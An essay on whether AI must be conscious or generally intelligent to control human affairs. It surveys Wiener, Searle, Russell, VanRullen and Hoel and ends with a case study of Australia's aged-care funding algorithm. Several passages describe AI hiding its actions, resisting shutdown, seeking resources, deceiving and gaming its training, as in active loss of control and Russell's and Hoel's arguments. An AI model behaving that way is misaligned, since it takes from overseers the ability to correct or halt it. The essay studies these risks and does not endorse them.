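# Does AI need consciousness or general intelligence to direct human life?

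## What directing human life means, and what sentient, narrow and general mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a broad term for machine-based systems that turn data into predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. These systems now help approve credit, moderate content, plan routes and manage warehouse staff. The worry that machines might one day run human affairs is as old as the computer, and Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all voiced it. People who worry about this usually assume that a machine would first have to become conscious, or as intelligent as a person at everything.

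People who argue about that assumption often have different things in mind, so a good part of their disagreement, though not all of it, is about words. Some picture a machine that wants power, has its own aims, understands that people stand in its way, and outwits them. Such a machine seems to need a mind, or at least a very broad intelligence. Others picture a benefits department where a program scores each claim and the clerks do whatever the score says. Nobody there thinks the program wants anything, yet whether the money arrives depends on its output. People who picture the power-hungry machine find it absurd that a scoring formula could direct anybody's life, while someone whose claim was refused finds it odd to wait for consciousness before worrying.

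### Consciousness, sentience and intelligence

A being has phenomenal consciousness if it has subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be that being. A person smelling coffee has subjective experience, and a brick presumably does not. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. A being could be conscious without being sentient, although many people use the two words interchangeably. An example would be a creature whose only experience is seeing an even grey field, which it finds neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

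Intelligence concerns what a system can do. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared ten definitions that psychologists had given and looked for what they shared. In all of them an individual deals with its surroundings, succeeds or fails at some goal, and has to cope with situations it could not fully foresee. Legg and Hutter boiled this down to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an agent is anything that receives signals from its surroundings and acts on them. The definition has lasted: *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still treats it as one of the main candidates, and notes that the pair had examined more than 70 others. They also gave it a mathematical form:

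$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent, μ is one environment out of the set E of computable ones, and V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length of the shortest program that generates it, and simpler environments count for more. Nobody can compute K exactly, so the formula is an ideal rather than a usable test. It has no term for experience and no list of required faculties. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of whatever capacities an agent has, and they object that defining it in terms of consciousness only replaces one hard-to-define word with another.

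On this understanding, a newborn baby is sentient because it feels pain, but not very intelligent because it can bring about very little. An objection to behavioural tests by the philosophers Ned Block and John Searle provides the opposite case, a machine that could keep up any conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table. Few people would think it had experiences. Block and Searle argue that it would also lack real intelligence, however well it performed. Legg and Hutter reply that the table would be impossibly large in practice, but they grant that the objection is logically sound and applies to any test that considers only behaviour.

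The objection matters less here than it might seem. If the table answered loan applications, applicants would receive the same loans and refusals whether or not any real understanding produced the answers. We can therefore ask what determines who gets a loan without first deciding what counts as "real intelligence".

### From narrow systems to general ones

Whether an AI system is narrow or general is a matter of degree. A narrow system does one task or works in one domain. It can be a fixed formula that ranks tenants by points, or a program that has learned from sales data how to price hotel rooms. A narrow system can still be very capable at its task. A chess engine, for example, can beat every human player, though it can only play chess. General-purpose AI performs many kinds of task without anyone rebuilding it for each. The main examples are large language models, the programs behind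 chatbots, which learn from vast amounts of text.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. Definitions differ on the standard it must meet. Some require it to match a typical adult, and others the best specialist in each field. Some require it to learn an unfamiliar job by itself, as a new employee would. So people who say AI cannot run anything important until it reaches AGI may mean different things, and those with a lower standard may think AGI is near when others think it is far off.

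The leading AI systems of late 2026 are broad by any earlier standard. Many work as agents that can plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human oversight and operate a user's browser or whole computer. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, models outperform PhD-level experts on some tests of biological and chemical knowledge that could be misused, and frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI.

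Narrow systems are still in use. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by 96 experts and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described them assigning tasks, monitoring output and rating workers in warehouses and call centres. Some also influence who gets hired or dismissed.

### What it is to be in control

Surprisingly little of the large literature on losing control to AI explains what control is. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports finding no common definition of "loss of control" that people could act on, either in writing about AI or in other safety-critical industries. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that being in control means being able to set goals that one can plausibly attain, and then reliably attaining them. This definition excludes foregone conclusions, so someone who wants the sun to rise does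 not control the sunrise. It also excludes luck, so a lottery winner was not in control of winning.

Chin and colleagues call whoever sets the goals an entity, and the means it uses a system. An entity may be a person, a company, a government or a loose group such as a research community. It need not be conscious, since a corporation can pursue profit without feeling anything. Chin and colleagues would count an AI as an entity on the same terms if its behaviour were goal-directed enough.

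They list four requirements. An entity must be able to set goals and to drop or replace them. A tourist stuck in traffic on the way to the airport can take another road or book a later flight, but one who insists on the planned road may lose the whole holiday. The entity also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. A bus company that plans its routes from its timetable app's data fails at sensing, because elderly passengers hardly show up in that data. A drunk driver may see an obstacle but fail at deciding what to do, and a driver whose brakes have failed cannot intervene.

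The entity also needs enough capacity to handle whatever disturbs its plans. Chin and colleagues take this requirement from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, who called it requisite variety. A heating system that copes with an ordinary winter may lack the power for a blizzard. A stronger system may also fail if its owner has capped it to save fuel, because unused capacity doesn't help. Finally, the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole. Suppose a delivery company pays a bonus for parcels scanned at the right address, and a driver scans the parcels there but keeps them. The driver has met every sub-goal the company records, but the customers haven't received their parcels.

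In that last case the driver is in control and the company is not. For Chin and colleagues, it never makes sense to ask whether control exists without asking who holds it and at what level. A shepherd with a good dog controls the flock without controlling each sheep. In the benefits office, a clerk who follows every score has lost control over individual claims, while the minister who ordered the software may have gained control over the budget. This supports the view that humans remain in charge of the systems they deploy, because someone higher up often did get what they wanted. But the minister's success doesn't show that the clerk still decides anything, or that the claimant has anyone to persuade.

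So people can also lose control without any AI gaining it. Control depends on capacity and a working loop, and a machine can overwhelm the capacity or break the loop. Chin and colleagues mention two booksellers on Amazon whose repricing programs reacted to each other until one book was priced at more than $23 million. The sellers couldn't sell the book at that price, and the programs gained nothing. They make the same point about courts, where fake evidence has become easy to generate but is still hard to check. It can overwhelm a court even if no computer decides any cases.

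The theorists Watson and Brezovec (2025) deny that anyone controls politics or public debate, and argue that outsiders can only perturb such systems. They recommend watching how a system behaves and shaping its conditions instead. Chin and colleagues answer that this is very close to what they mean by control. Their reply seems fair, since their definition requires reliable results but not command.

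A more awkward problem is that the definition is very broad. By this standard, people who miss a train have lost control of something. Chin and colleagues say outright that losses of control are commonplace and long predate advanced AI. The framework is therefore useful for locating where control has failed, and for whom. It cannot by itself show that software runs anything, because bad weather also takes control away from people without running their lives.

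### Influencing a decision and directing it

A system directs a domain when its outputs determine what happens there and people cannot or do not correct them. Otherwise, it only influences what people decide.

A route planner can either influence a trip or direct it. A driver who knows the town might look at the suggested route, see that it passes a school at closing time, and go another way. In that case the planner has only influenced the trip. If the same driver is in a strange city at night and follows every instruction, the planner directs the route. It also directs a courier whose employer penalises every deviation, because the courier has to follow the route even if they know it is wrong. These cases differ in the driver's knowledge and the employer's rules, but the same planner is used in all of them, and it is no less narrow and no closer to consciousness when it directs the route.

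How often people follow a system can be a misleading measure of how much it directs them. Suppose a planner gives good routes on 90 trips out of 100 and bad ones on 10. A careful driver spots 8 of the bad routes and a careless driver spots none. The careful driver still follows the planner on 92 trips and the careless one on all 100, so their behaviour looks similar. Their correction rates, the share of the system's wrong outputs that a human reviewer corrects, differ much more, at 80% for the careful driver and zero for the careless one. But measuring this rate requires somebody to know independently which outputs were wrong, and outside experiments often nobody does.

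The level of the decision also matters. In every version of the story, somebody other than the planner chose the destination. Chin and colleagues use navigation software as an example of AI that strengthens control, because a program that detects a closed road and suggests another route helps the driver change a small goal and keep the larger one. The planner can still be said to direct the turns. To direct a human life, a system would have to decide larger matters, such as whether someone gets a job, a home or a loan, or decide so many small ones that little remains for the person to choose.

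### Passive and active loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 uses "control" more narrowly than Chin and colleagues do, to mean the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it behaves in unwanted ways. Loss of control then means that nobody controls one or more general-purpose systems and there is "no clear path" to regaining control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), similarly refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sets the condition that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

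People can have control over a machine without having control over their own affairs, or the reverse. A train passenger cannot stop the locomotive but still gets to work. Air Canada could presumably have switched off its customer chatbot at any time, but in 2022 the chatbot promised a passenger a discount that company policy did not allow.

The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 distinguishes passive from active loss of control. In the passive kind, people hand important decisions to AI systems and then stop exercising effective oversight. This may happen because the decisions are too opaque, complex or fast to follow, or because people trust the system and nobody requires them to check it. The concern rests partly on research into automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output and discount evidence against it. Competition can increase the risk, since a company or government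 that fears falling behind may delegate more than it would like to.

In active loss of control, the system undermines oversight, for instance by hiding what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down. Someone may have designed or instructed it to do so, or the behaviour may arise without anyone intending it. Most research has been on the unintended kind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* keeps the distinction between passive and active loss of control, and adds that people could also lose control gradually as AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence.

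Passive loss depends mostly on what people do. The system only has to produce outputs that others accept and act on, and a fixed formula can do that. Active loss is much harder to bring about because the system has to get around people who are trying to stop it, which probably takes planning, deception and technical skill across several domains. The *Singapore Consensus* judged in July 2026 that such abilities were growing but still fell short of what a loss of control would take. Neither kind requires sentience by definition. The *International AI Safety Report* says that its use of words like "scheming" does not presuppose that a system is in any way sentient.

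However, these definitions cannot settle whether AI needs general intelligence to direct human life. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions only general-purpose systems in its account of losing control because it covers only those systems, so its wording is not evidence that narrow systems are harmless.

The scoring program in that office directs the claims today, but a clerk who has stopped reading the files could start again tomorrow. This is not yet loss of control in the strict sense, which also requires that regaining control be impossible or ruinously expensive. So AI fairly clearly doesn't need general intelligence to direct human life if that means people obey the software. It is much less certain whether AI would need general intelligence to direct people who are trying to switch it off.

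## Whether control requires consciousness

In May 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* that people could lose control of the machines they build. Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied there that September that a machine has no will of its own. People have had roughly the same argument ever since, though most now talk about consciousness instead of will.

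In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it does. His counterexample was IBM's checkers program, which rated each possible move by adding up weighted factors such as pieces gained and mobility. From time to time it stopped playing, reviewed past games and looked for the weights that best fitted the wins. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

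Wiener thought the makers of such machines had already lost full control of them. He did not think the machines were smarter than people overall, and he expected the brain to stay ahead in some respects for a long time. He worried mainly about their speed, because people can only correct a machine if they understand what it is doing while there is still time to act. He compared people who understand too late to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he cannot feel where his limbs are. An off switch does little to help an owner who cannot tell when to press it. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he attributed the danger of computers getting the upper hand to people's "intellectual laziness".

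Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces a passage in which Samuel answered that a machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will". He argued that any intentions it seems to have belong to the programmer, or follow from the programmer's intentions by rules the programmer specified. To think otherwise, he wrote, one must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion too. He seems not to have changed his mind, since his later comments in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* praised an earlier, calmer paper of Wiener's and described the later worries as an "obsession".

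Samuel was right that the checkers program got its aim from its programmer, but Wiener had not said that machines have wills. In one of Wiener's examples, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt, with a mountain of unsalable bottles, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory followed the owner's instruction throughout, so Samuel could trace the intention back to the owner, but that would not prevent the bankruptcy.

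### Why a motive might need a mind

Samuel's passage is about will and does not mention experience. The philosopher John Searle connected the two in "What Your Computer Can't Know", his 2014 review of *Superintelligence* in *The New York Review of Books*. In that book, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that machines far more intelligent than people might destroy humanity.

Searle's argument starts from a difference between a person's thoughts and a computer's electrical states. A person's thought that Obama is president is about Obama, whether or not anybody else interprets it. But in an earlier exchange about neuroscience, Searle held that his computer contains information only because conscious people attribute information to it. If so, nothing inside the machine is a belief or a desire in its own right, and a machine with no desires cannot have a motive.

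Searle applied this to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Kasparov had to be conscious that he was playing chess, that he had opened with a particular pawn and that a knight was threatening his queen. Deep Blue was conscious of nothing, so in Searle's view it did not literally play chess. He thought a superintelligent computer would likewise have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", so the idea that it could decide to destroy us was confused.

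More recently, Schroeder (2024) argues in *Theoretical Unification of the Fractured Aspects of Information* that humanity would truly lose control only to a system that could compete with it. Such a system would have to be conscious and aware of itself, have volition and be able to choose its own values. Otherwise, Schroeder writes, "the main threat to humanity is humanity itself". Ecosystems, economies and cultures already run outside anyone's control, but they do not set or change their own goals, and people mostly understand the forces that drive them, which gives us some hope of managing them.

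This claim is narrower than it first appears, because Schroeder also says that a virus escaping from a laboratory may be as dangerous as an escaped AI, and worries about AI systems that learn to build more of themselves. On this view, unconscious things can escape our control and do enormous damage, but they can't be rivals. It is less clear why choosing goals should require experience, and Schroeder does not really argue for that step. Chin and colleagues also require whoever is in control to be able to set and drop goals, but they think a company can do this. The hope that we can control well-understood forces also seems optimistic, since banks still fail even though economists understand bank runs fairly well.

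### The reply from behaviour

Most people who work on AI risk give some version of the same three-step reply to Searle.

One argument that control does not require consciousness is that harm depends on what a system does. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, gave the example of self-driving cars, which can hurt people whether or not they experience the road. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, gave a financial example of software causing harm without malice. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital ran defective code that made millions of automated trades in 45 minutes and cost the firm $440 million.

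Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) argues from cases like this that if governments treat consciousness as the threshold for real danger, they will be late to deal with harm that is already happening. The article blames systems that do exactly what people ask, which doesn't fit Knight Capital, where the code was faulty. Its example of military drones that cut their own communication links is also doubtful, because a US Air Force colonel told a similar story in 2023 and then explained that it was a thought experiment.

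Second, we can define a goal by behaviour. A system pursues an outcome if it keeps steering towards it when circumstances change. Deep Blue pursued checkmate, because when Kasparov blocked one line of attack it found another. A falling rock that lands on a ledge won't go round it, so it isn't pursuing the ground. MIRI is willing to drop the word "goal" and talk only about which outcomes a system tends to bring about. It asks the reader to imagine being trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue moves a robotic knight that can crush people. That person would want to know how good Deep Blue is at winning, and would not much care whether it meets Searle's standard for playing chess.

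Goals of this thin kind are enough to produce the trouble that Wiener described. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom MIRI quotes, gives the reason in terms of optimisation. Suppose the state of the world depends on *n* variables, but the objective that people give a machine mentions only *k* of them:

$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_n} f(x_1,\dots,x_k), \qquad k < n$$

When the objective depends on only *k* of *n* variables, the machine has no reason to keep the others at sensible values, and it will push any of them to an extreme if that improves the objective even slightly. In the bottle factory, the objective counts bottles produced but not bottles unsold, so the unsold stock grows for as long as the machinery runs. Russell adds that a sufficiently capable system will try to keep itself running and acquire resources because both help with almost any task, so on his account self-preservation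 doesn't require a fear of death.

The third step is that adding experience changes no outcome if behaviour stays the same. Russell has an example for this too, which the neuroscientist Rufin VanRullen quotes in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (2025). In it, someone hands you a program and asks whether it threatens humanity. You analyse the code and find that running it will destroy the human race. Then you learn that the program will be conscious when it runs. Russell says this should not change your prediction.

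The example can sound as if it assumes that consciousness has no effects, but it doesn't need to. If consciousness does affect what the program does, a correct analysis of the code has already counted the effect. In symbols, let *O* be the outcome, *B* everything the system does, and *C* whether it is conscious:

$$P(O \mid B, C) = P(O \mid B)$$

Once we know how a system behaves, knowing whether it is conscious doesn't help us predict the outcome any better. But consciousness and behavior may still be related. Perhaps conscious systems behave better than others, or perhaps only conscious systems can behave in certain ways. Russell's example starts with a finished program, so it doesn't show whether anyone could have written that program without making it conscious.

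### Companies as a test case

Companies are a familiar example of something that pursues goals without feeling anything. A firm can pursue a market for decades, even as everyone who works there retires and is replaced. If one product fails, the firm tries another, and it may lobby to change a law that gets in its way.

A company's motives are often just those of the conscious people in it, but not always. Suppose three directors must decide whether to build a plant, and their rules require them to build if a majority thinks it profitable and a majority thinks it lawful. The first director thinks it profitable but unlawful. The second thinks it lawful but unprofitable. The third thinks it both profitable and lawful. Each question passes by two votes to one, so the company builds, although two of the three directors are against building. The decision results more from the company's procedure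 than from anyone's wishes.

Searle could still answer that each vote came from a conscious person, and that the company would do nothing without such people. That seems right, so companies show only that the thing pursuing a goal need not itself have experiences. Deep Blue is a better example of a goal being pursued with no conscious being anywhere in the process.

### Does the reply change the subject?

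In the passage that Hibbard quotes, Searle anticipates this reply. He grants that behaviour is enough "for many purposes", and says that if a computer can fly planes, drive cars and win at chess, nobody needs to care whether it is conscious. But he denies that a machine could be malicious. He says that if we are worried about a maliciously motivated superintelligence, the malice has to be real, and that real malice requires consciousness.

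Pointing to Knight Capital does change the subject from malice, because the case doesn't show that software can hate anyone. But Searle was more concerned with malice than Bostrom was. As MIRI notes, Bostrom's definition of superintelligence left open whether the machine has experiences, and he said in a footnote that whether a machine could have "true intentionality" seemed irrelevant to his concerns. His scenario needs a machine that plans very well and treats people as obstacles or raw material. MIRI compares such a machine to an invasive species, which can drive its competitors to extinction without hating them.

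Searle also concluded that superintelligent computers rising up and killing us "is not a real danger". This follows from their lack of real motives only if a machine without real motives will not behave as if it had them. His account of meaning does not provide that premise, and his own example counts against it, because he finds it easy to imagine robots that a conscious person has programmed to kill every human they recognise.

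Searle may have used the phrase "all by themselves" because he thought there would always be a person behind the machine, a view close to Samuel's. But that person may not want what happens, just as Knight Capital did not want to lose $440 million. Searle's position holds up mainly as a point about responsibility. If machines have no motives, we should blame the people who build and run them. That matters a good deal for the law, but it would not make the robotic knight any less dangerous to somebody facing it.

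Philosophers still dispute the premise. In *What your computer still can't know*, Pietarinen defends Searle against an attempted refutation by the logician Selmer Bringsjord. He bases the defence on limits to what a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute apart from observations of its output. Others set the question aside. A commenter on Forumite's online post *Searle vs Bostrom* (2022) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who stipulates that intelligence means behaviour. Chalmers says that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were "truly conscious or intelligent".

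So the reply works against Searle's conclusion, though it doesn't challenge his theory of mind. It can still be taken too far. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) lists "AI Can't be Conscious" as a standard objection to worrying about AI and dismisses it in a couple of sentences, arguing that the risk doesn't depend on machines having experiences. That is a bit quick, because consciousness might still affect how machines behave.

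### Making an existing system conscious

VanRullen takes up that possibility in a paper on existential risk, revised in May 2026. He defines existential risk as the threat from a system with both the capability and the objective, direct or indirect, to eradicate humanity. Eradication is much more extreme than a scoring program deciding who gets benefits, but it is the case where people most often think consciousness must matter.

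VanRullen draws a chart with intelligence, in Legg and Hutter's sense, on one axis and consciousness on the other. On this chart, a system can move along either axis without moving along the other, and the risk rises only with intelligence. He thinks people tend to assume that intelligence and consciousness rise together because more intelligent animals seem to have richer inner lives, so they expect AI to become conscious as it gets better at tasks.

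He imagines a magic wand that makes an existing AI system conscious without changing its intelligence. He thinks the result would be a conscious being about as clever as a cockroach, a mouse or possibly a parrot. It is hard to see how such a creature would end the world. He admits that the comparison with animals is misleading, since mice are in many ways better than AI at handling the real world.

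The wand shows that consciousness without ability is not dangerous, but it can't show that great ability is possible without consciousness, because VanRullen stipulates that the two are separable. The wand also holds intelligence fixed but not the system's objectives, a gap that his own definition of the risk brings out. A capable system that began to suffer might start trying to make the suffering stop. VanRullen comes close to this point later, when he says that a conscious AI might wipe out humanity because people had mistreated it. In that scenario, consciousness creates the danger by changing what the system tries to do.

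He places current AI at the low end of both axes, and acknowledges that the intelligence placement is a matter of opinion. He argues that these systems generalise poorly beyond their training and do well on tests mainly because that training now covers so much. Even if that explains their success, the cockroach comparison looks badly out of date at the end of 2026, given the test results that the *Singapore Consensus* reports. His main argument still holds if current systems are moved up the intelligence axis, but the thought experiment becomes less comforting, because more intelligent systems are more dangerous on his chart, whether or not they are conscious.

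VanRullen places today's systems low on the consciousness axis for a separate reason. He assumes that experience requires grounding, meaning that a system has learned how its words and symbols connect with what it senses and does. A person who says "chocolate" has smelled and eaten it, while a language model has mainly learned which words appear near "chocolate". He thinks that even models that handle images start with language and add the senses later, whereas animals start with the senses. He calls these assumptions reasonable but unproven. If they are wrong and today's systems are already conscious, he notes, then conscious AI did not immediately cause human extinction.

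### Empathy and ability

VanRullen allows for two ways in which consciousness could change the risk after all, and they pull in opposite directions.

A conscious AI might be safer because it could feel empathy. If empathy means sharing another being's feelings, then something with no feelings can't have it. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano calls machines without this capacity "sociopaths", though actual sociopaths are conscious. VanRullen knows of at least two companies that promote artificial consciousness partly as a safety measure, but he says consciousness would be necessary for empathy without being sufficient. The machine might also need something like a human body, or an ability to work out what others are thinking. He also notes that conscious beings are responsible for nuclear proliferation and global warming.

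In the opposite scenario, the most advanced abilities require consciousness. VanRullen calls this "conscious supremacy", a term he adapts from the researcher Ken Mogi by analogy with quantum computers, which can do some calculations that ordinary computers in practice cannot. Scientists have linked consciousness with forming concepts, monitoring one's own thinking and slow, deliberate reasoning. If any of these depends on experience, developers who keep enlarging unconscious systems will eventually reach a limit. To get past it, they would have to build in whatever produces consciousness, perhaps without realising it. Only conscious systems would then be capable enough to be dangerous.

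If this is true, the popular assumption is partly right, because a machine would need consciousness to overpower people who were resisting it, though not to price hotel rooms or score benefit claims. MIRI, which otherwise concedes little to Searle, says we can't rule out this possibility because nobody knows what problem consciousness evolved to solve.

There is some evidence against the theory of conscious supremacy. AI systems already do much planning and reasoning, so if they are not conscious, those abilities don't require consciousness, at least up to the level the systems have reached. Each new ability they gain leaves fewer that might require it. But this inference depends on the assumption that the systems are unconscious. VanRullen thinks they probably are unconscious. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks that language models are already conscious, and someone who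 agrees with him can keep the theory whatever AI learns to do next. Until there is a trustworthy test for consciousness, it will be hard to prove either of them wrong.

Whether control requires consciousness may not matter much in practice. Even if some abilities depend on consciousness, as conscious supremacy holds, a dangerous system would still show those abilities, and people could test for them without settling whether the system felt anything.

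### Machines that know they feel nothing

The consciousness researcher Erik Hoel thinks settling the question would make us much safer. In *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026), he proposes that engineers build AI to which no plausible theory of consciousness could apply. He calls such systems qualiaphobic, after "qualia", the philosophers' word for the felt qualities of experience.

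Hoel's model of an unconscious system is the enormous lookup table from Ned Block's objection to behavioural tests. He treats a theory of consciousness as a function that takes in data about a system and predicts what, if anything, it experiences. Most theories need data about the system's internal workings, such as feedback loops or a model of its own attention. A lookup table has almost none, since it only matches an input to an entry and reads out the answer. Only theories based purely on behaviour could still apply to it, and Hoel thinks these are hopeless for other reasons. So one way to make a neural network less likely to be conscious is to make it more like a table. Another is to break up its processing so that it could never have a unified experience.

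The safety argument is that a system with good reason to believe it is unconscious could have no selfish objection to people shutting it down, since nobody would be there to lose anything. It also could not decide that its own happiness outweighs ours and that humanity should make way for it. People would have no reason to give it rights, and Hoel thinks that giving AI rights would quickly disempower humans. Developers could also reset it or put it through unpleasant tests without guilt.

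Graziano wants machines to be conscious so that they will care about us, while Hoel wants them to be unconscious so that they will have no interests that conflict with ours. The two policies can't both be best, but Graziano may be right about the risk of indifference and Hoel about the risk of rivalry.

Hoel's proposal mainly helps with rivalry. The bottle factory has no self-regarding reasons, and it still ruins its owner. Russell's argument about self-preservation raises a similar difficulty. A system that stays switched on to finish a task is not doing so for its own welfare, so proving to it that it has no welfare would not obviously change its plan. Hoel concedes in a footnote that an unconscious AI might resist shutdown for the greater good, and he accepts that undetectable deception, gaming of the training process and human misuse would remain.

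Hoel's argument depends largely on what an AI believes about its own consciousness. An AI that wrongly believed it was unconscious would presumably behave just as well as one that was right. The argument also requires the AI to be disposed to act on moral arguments, which may be harder to guarantee than the belief.

### What people believe about the machine

Public beliefs about AI consciousness can matter too, whether or not they are correct. In *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024) consider four possible futures, based on whether AI is conscious and whether society believes it is. They judge it worst if AI is conscious and people deny it, mainly because of the suffering that could follow. The next worst is for people to believe wrongly that AI is conscious. Human disempowerment is among the risks they examine whether or not society believes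 AI is conscious.

A machine could gain influence without any new ability if people believed it had feelings. They might vote to give it legal rights, as Hoel fears. VanRullen describes users who fall in love with chatbots, and worries that some could harm themselves or others for the sake of what they imagine the AI wants. More ordinarily, people who think a chatbot is conscious may trust it more and do what it suggests.

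Clara Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Stephen Fleming tested this last idea in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025). In their preregistered experiment, 410 people rated how capable a language model was of consciousness and other mental states. Participants then made a series of decisions and could revise each one after seeing advice from a language model. The researchers compared the ratings with how often people took the advice.

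People who thought the model was more conscious were not more likely to follow its advice, and the statistical analysis gave strong evidence against a positive link. People who rated the model higher on a broader measure of experience, which included emotions, took its advice less. Ratings of intelligence, meaning abilities such as reasoning and planning, had a strong positive correlation with taking the advice.

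This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that persuading someone a chatbot has feelings would make them trust it less. Another factor, such as how much people know about the technology, might affect both. Taking a chatbot's advice in an experiment is also very different from being in love with it, and someone who ignores its advice might still do a great deal to protect it. But in the everyday case, when people ask a machine what to do and then do it, they appear to follow it because they think it is clever, not because they think it is conscious.

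## How rules and scores are given authority over people

The people in the experiment were free to ignore the chatbot's advice. An institution can take that freedom away by making a system's output binding, and then it hardly matters whether anyone thinks the system is clever. The system doesn't need much ability either, because a points formula is enough if a law or contract obliges people to act on the result.

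### Home care in Australia

Since 1 November 2025, older Australians who want government-funded help at home have had to be assessed with the Integrated Assessment Tool, a long digital questionnaire with a scoring algorithm. The algorithm assigns people who qualify for the Support at Home program to one of eight funding levels. *What do Support at Home classifications mean?*, a guide from the care company Mable, lists yearly budgets at launch from A$10,731 for level 1 to A$78,106 for level 8. Someone placed at level 3 who should have been at level 4 misses out on about A$7,700 a year that could pay for help with showering and meals.

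According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *How aged care needs assessments work*, an assessor usually visits the person at home. Officials told a Senate inquiry that assessors did about 24% of assessments by phone, The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports. The assessor works through 13 sections of questions on topics such as health, social support and the home itself. The tool also includes 11 validated health tests, and a complex assessment can take three hours. Assessors can type notes in free-text boxes to help them write a support plan afterwards, but the algorithm does not use these notes.

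Internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law describe an algorithm with three layers. The first covers what the person can do, and the second covers how well existing help meets the person's needs. The third adds "compounding factors", which make life harder for one person than for another with the same abilities and help. Suppose two men need help to shower and neither has any. If one also has dementia, the third layer may move him to a higher level.

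The Aged Care Rules 2025 (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025) define the compounding factors as scores on six groups of questions about cognition and medical matters, social life, bladder and bowel problems, any carer's situation, psychological state, and physical health and frailty. The Rules do not give the regression equations that turn those scores into a result. An official wrote in an internal email in October 2025 that outside experts could still examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". But *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* (Laura Davy, 2026) reports that people had asked for the technical specifications and not received them.

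### Why assessors cannot change the result

Formally, a person makes the decision. A second official, the assessment delegate, reviews the assessor's recommendations and approves the funding level. But the delegate has to follow the criteria in the Rules, and the department says these leave no room for a different answer. In talking points from the eve of the launch, it told assessment organisations that if the algorithm recommended level 5, the assessor would accept it.

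The software had an override button that prompted staff for a reason. Staff were allowed to use it to recommend residential care or certain short-term programs, such as end-of-life care, but not to move someone from level 3 to level 4. The department said it would monitor use of the button and raise improper use with assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts. Assessors could therefore have overridden the result in the software, but the law and the contracts prevented them.

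At the Senate inquiry, independent senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for. Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary at the department, replied that the delegate checks that the assessor has filled in the tool properly. According to The Medical Republic, she said the human decision is to run the algorithm and confirm that the answers accurately describe the person.

Delegates can reopen a finished assessment once so that the assessor can correct a mistake, such as recording that a woman walks unaided when she uses a frame. If every answer is right and the level is still too low, reopening the assessment doesn't help, because an honest assessor has nothing to change.

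A workforce guide from May 2025 let assessors either accept the tool's results or adjust them (HelloCare, 2025). Yet the Senate inquiry heard that the decision to remove this override dated from the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, about a year before the guide. When senators asked who had decided, the senior official Greg Pugh said only that the decision was "made by government". Caitlyn Rintoul reported in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* that officials also admitted nobody had consulted on the final algorithm.

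### What the trials tested

The department defends the algorithm partly by pointing to the roughly 22,000 assessments behind it, which assessors completed in a three-month trial that began in April 2023. It hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the trial data. The consultants noted that a human might still make the final funding decision, and treated this as an important limitation of their opinion. Their review did not cover whether the system would work well enough to remove that human. They also thought it prudent to run such a system for a while before letting it affect anyone's funding.

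Assessors hardly used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, although cognition is one of the compounding factors. An earlier trial in 2022, in which actors played the older people, allowed a human to override the algorithm. The government therefore tested the questions but not the arrangement it launched, in which assessors cannot override the algorithm.

Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman* raises a statistical worry about the 11 health tests, which is that their error rates compound when an assessor uses them together. Imagine that each test is right for 95% of people and that the errors are independent. The chance that all 11 are right for a given person is then

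$$0.95^{11} \approx 0.57$$

or only 57%. The real figure is probably better, because many people don't need every test and a small error often leaves the funding level unchanged. Still, somebody has to validate the combined score, and checking each test separately doesn't do that.

### The case for the algorithm

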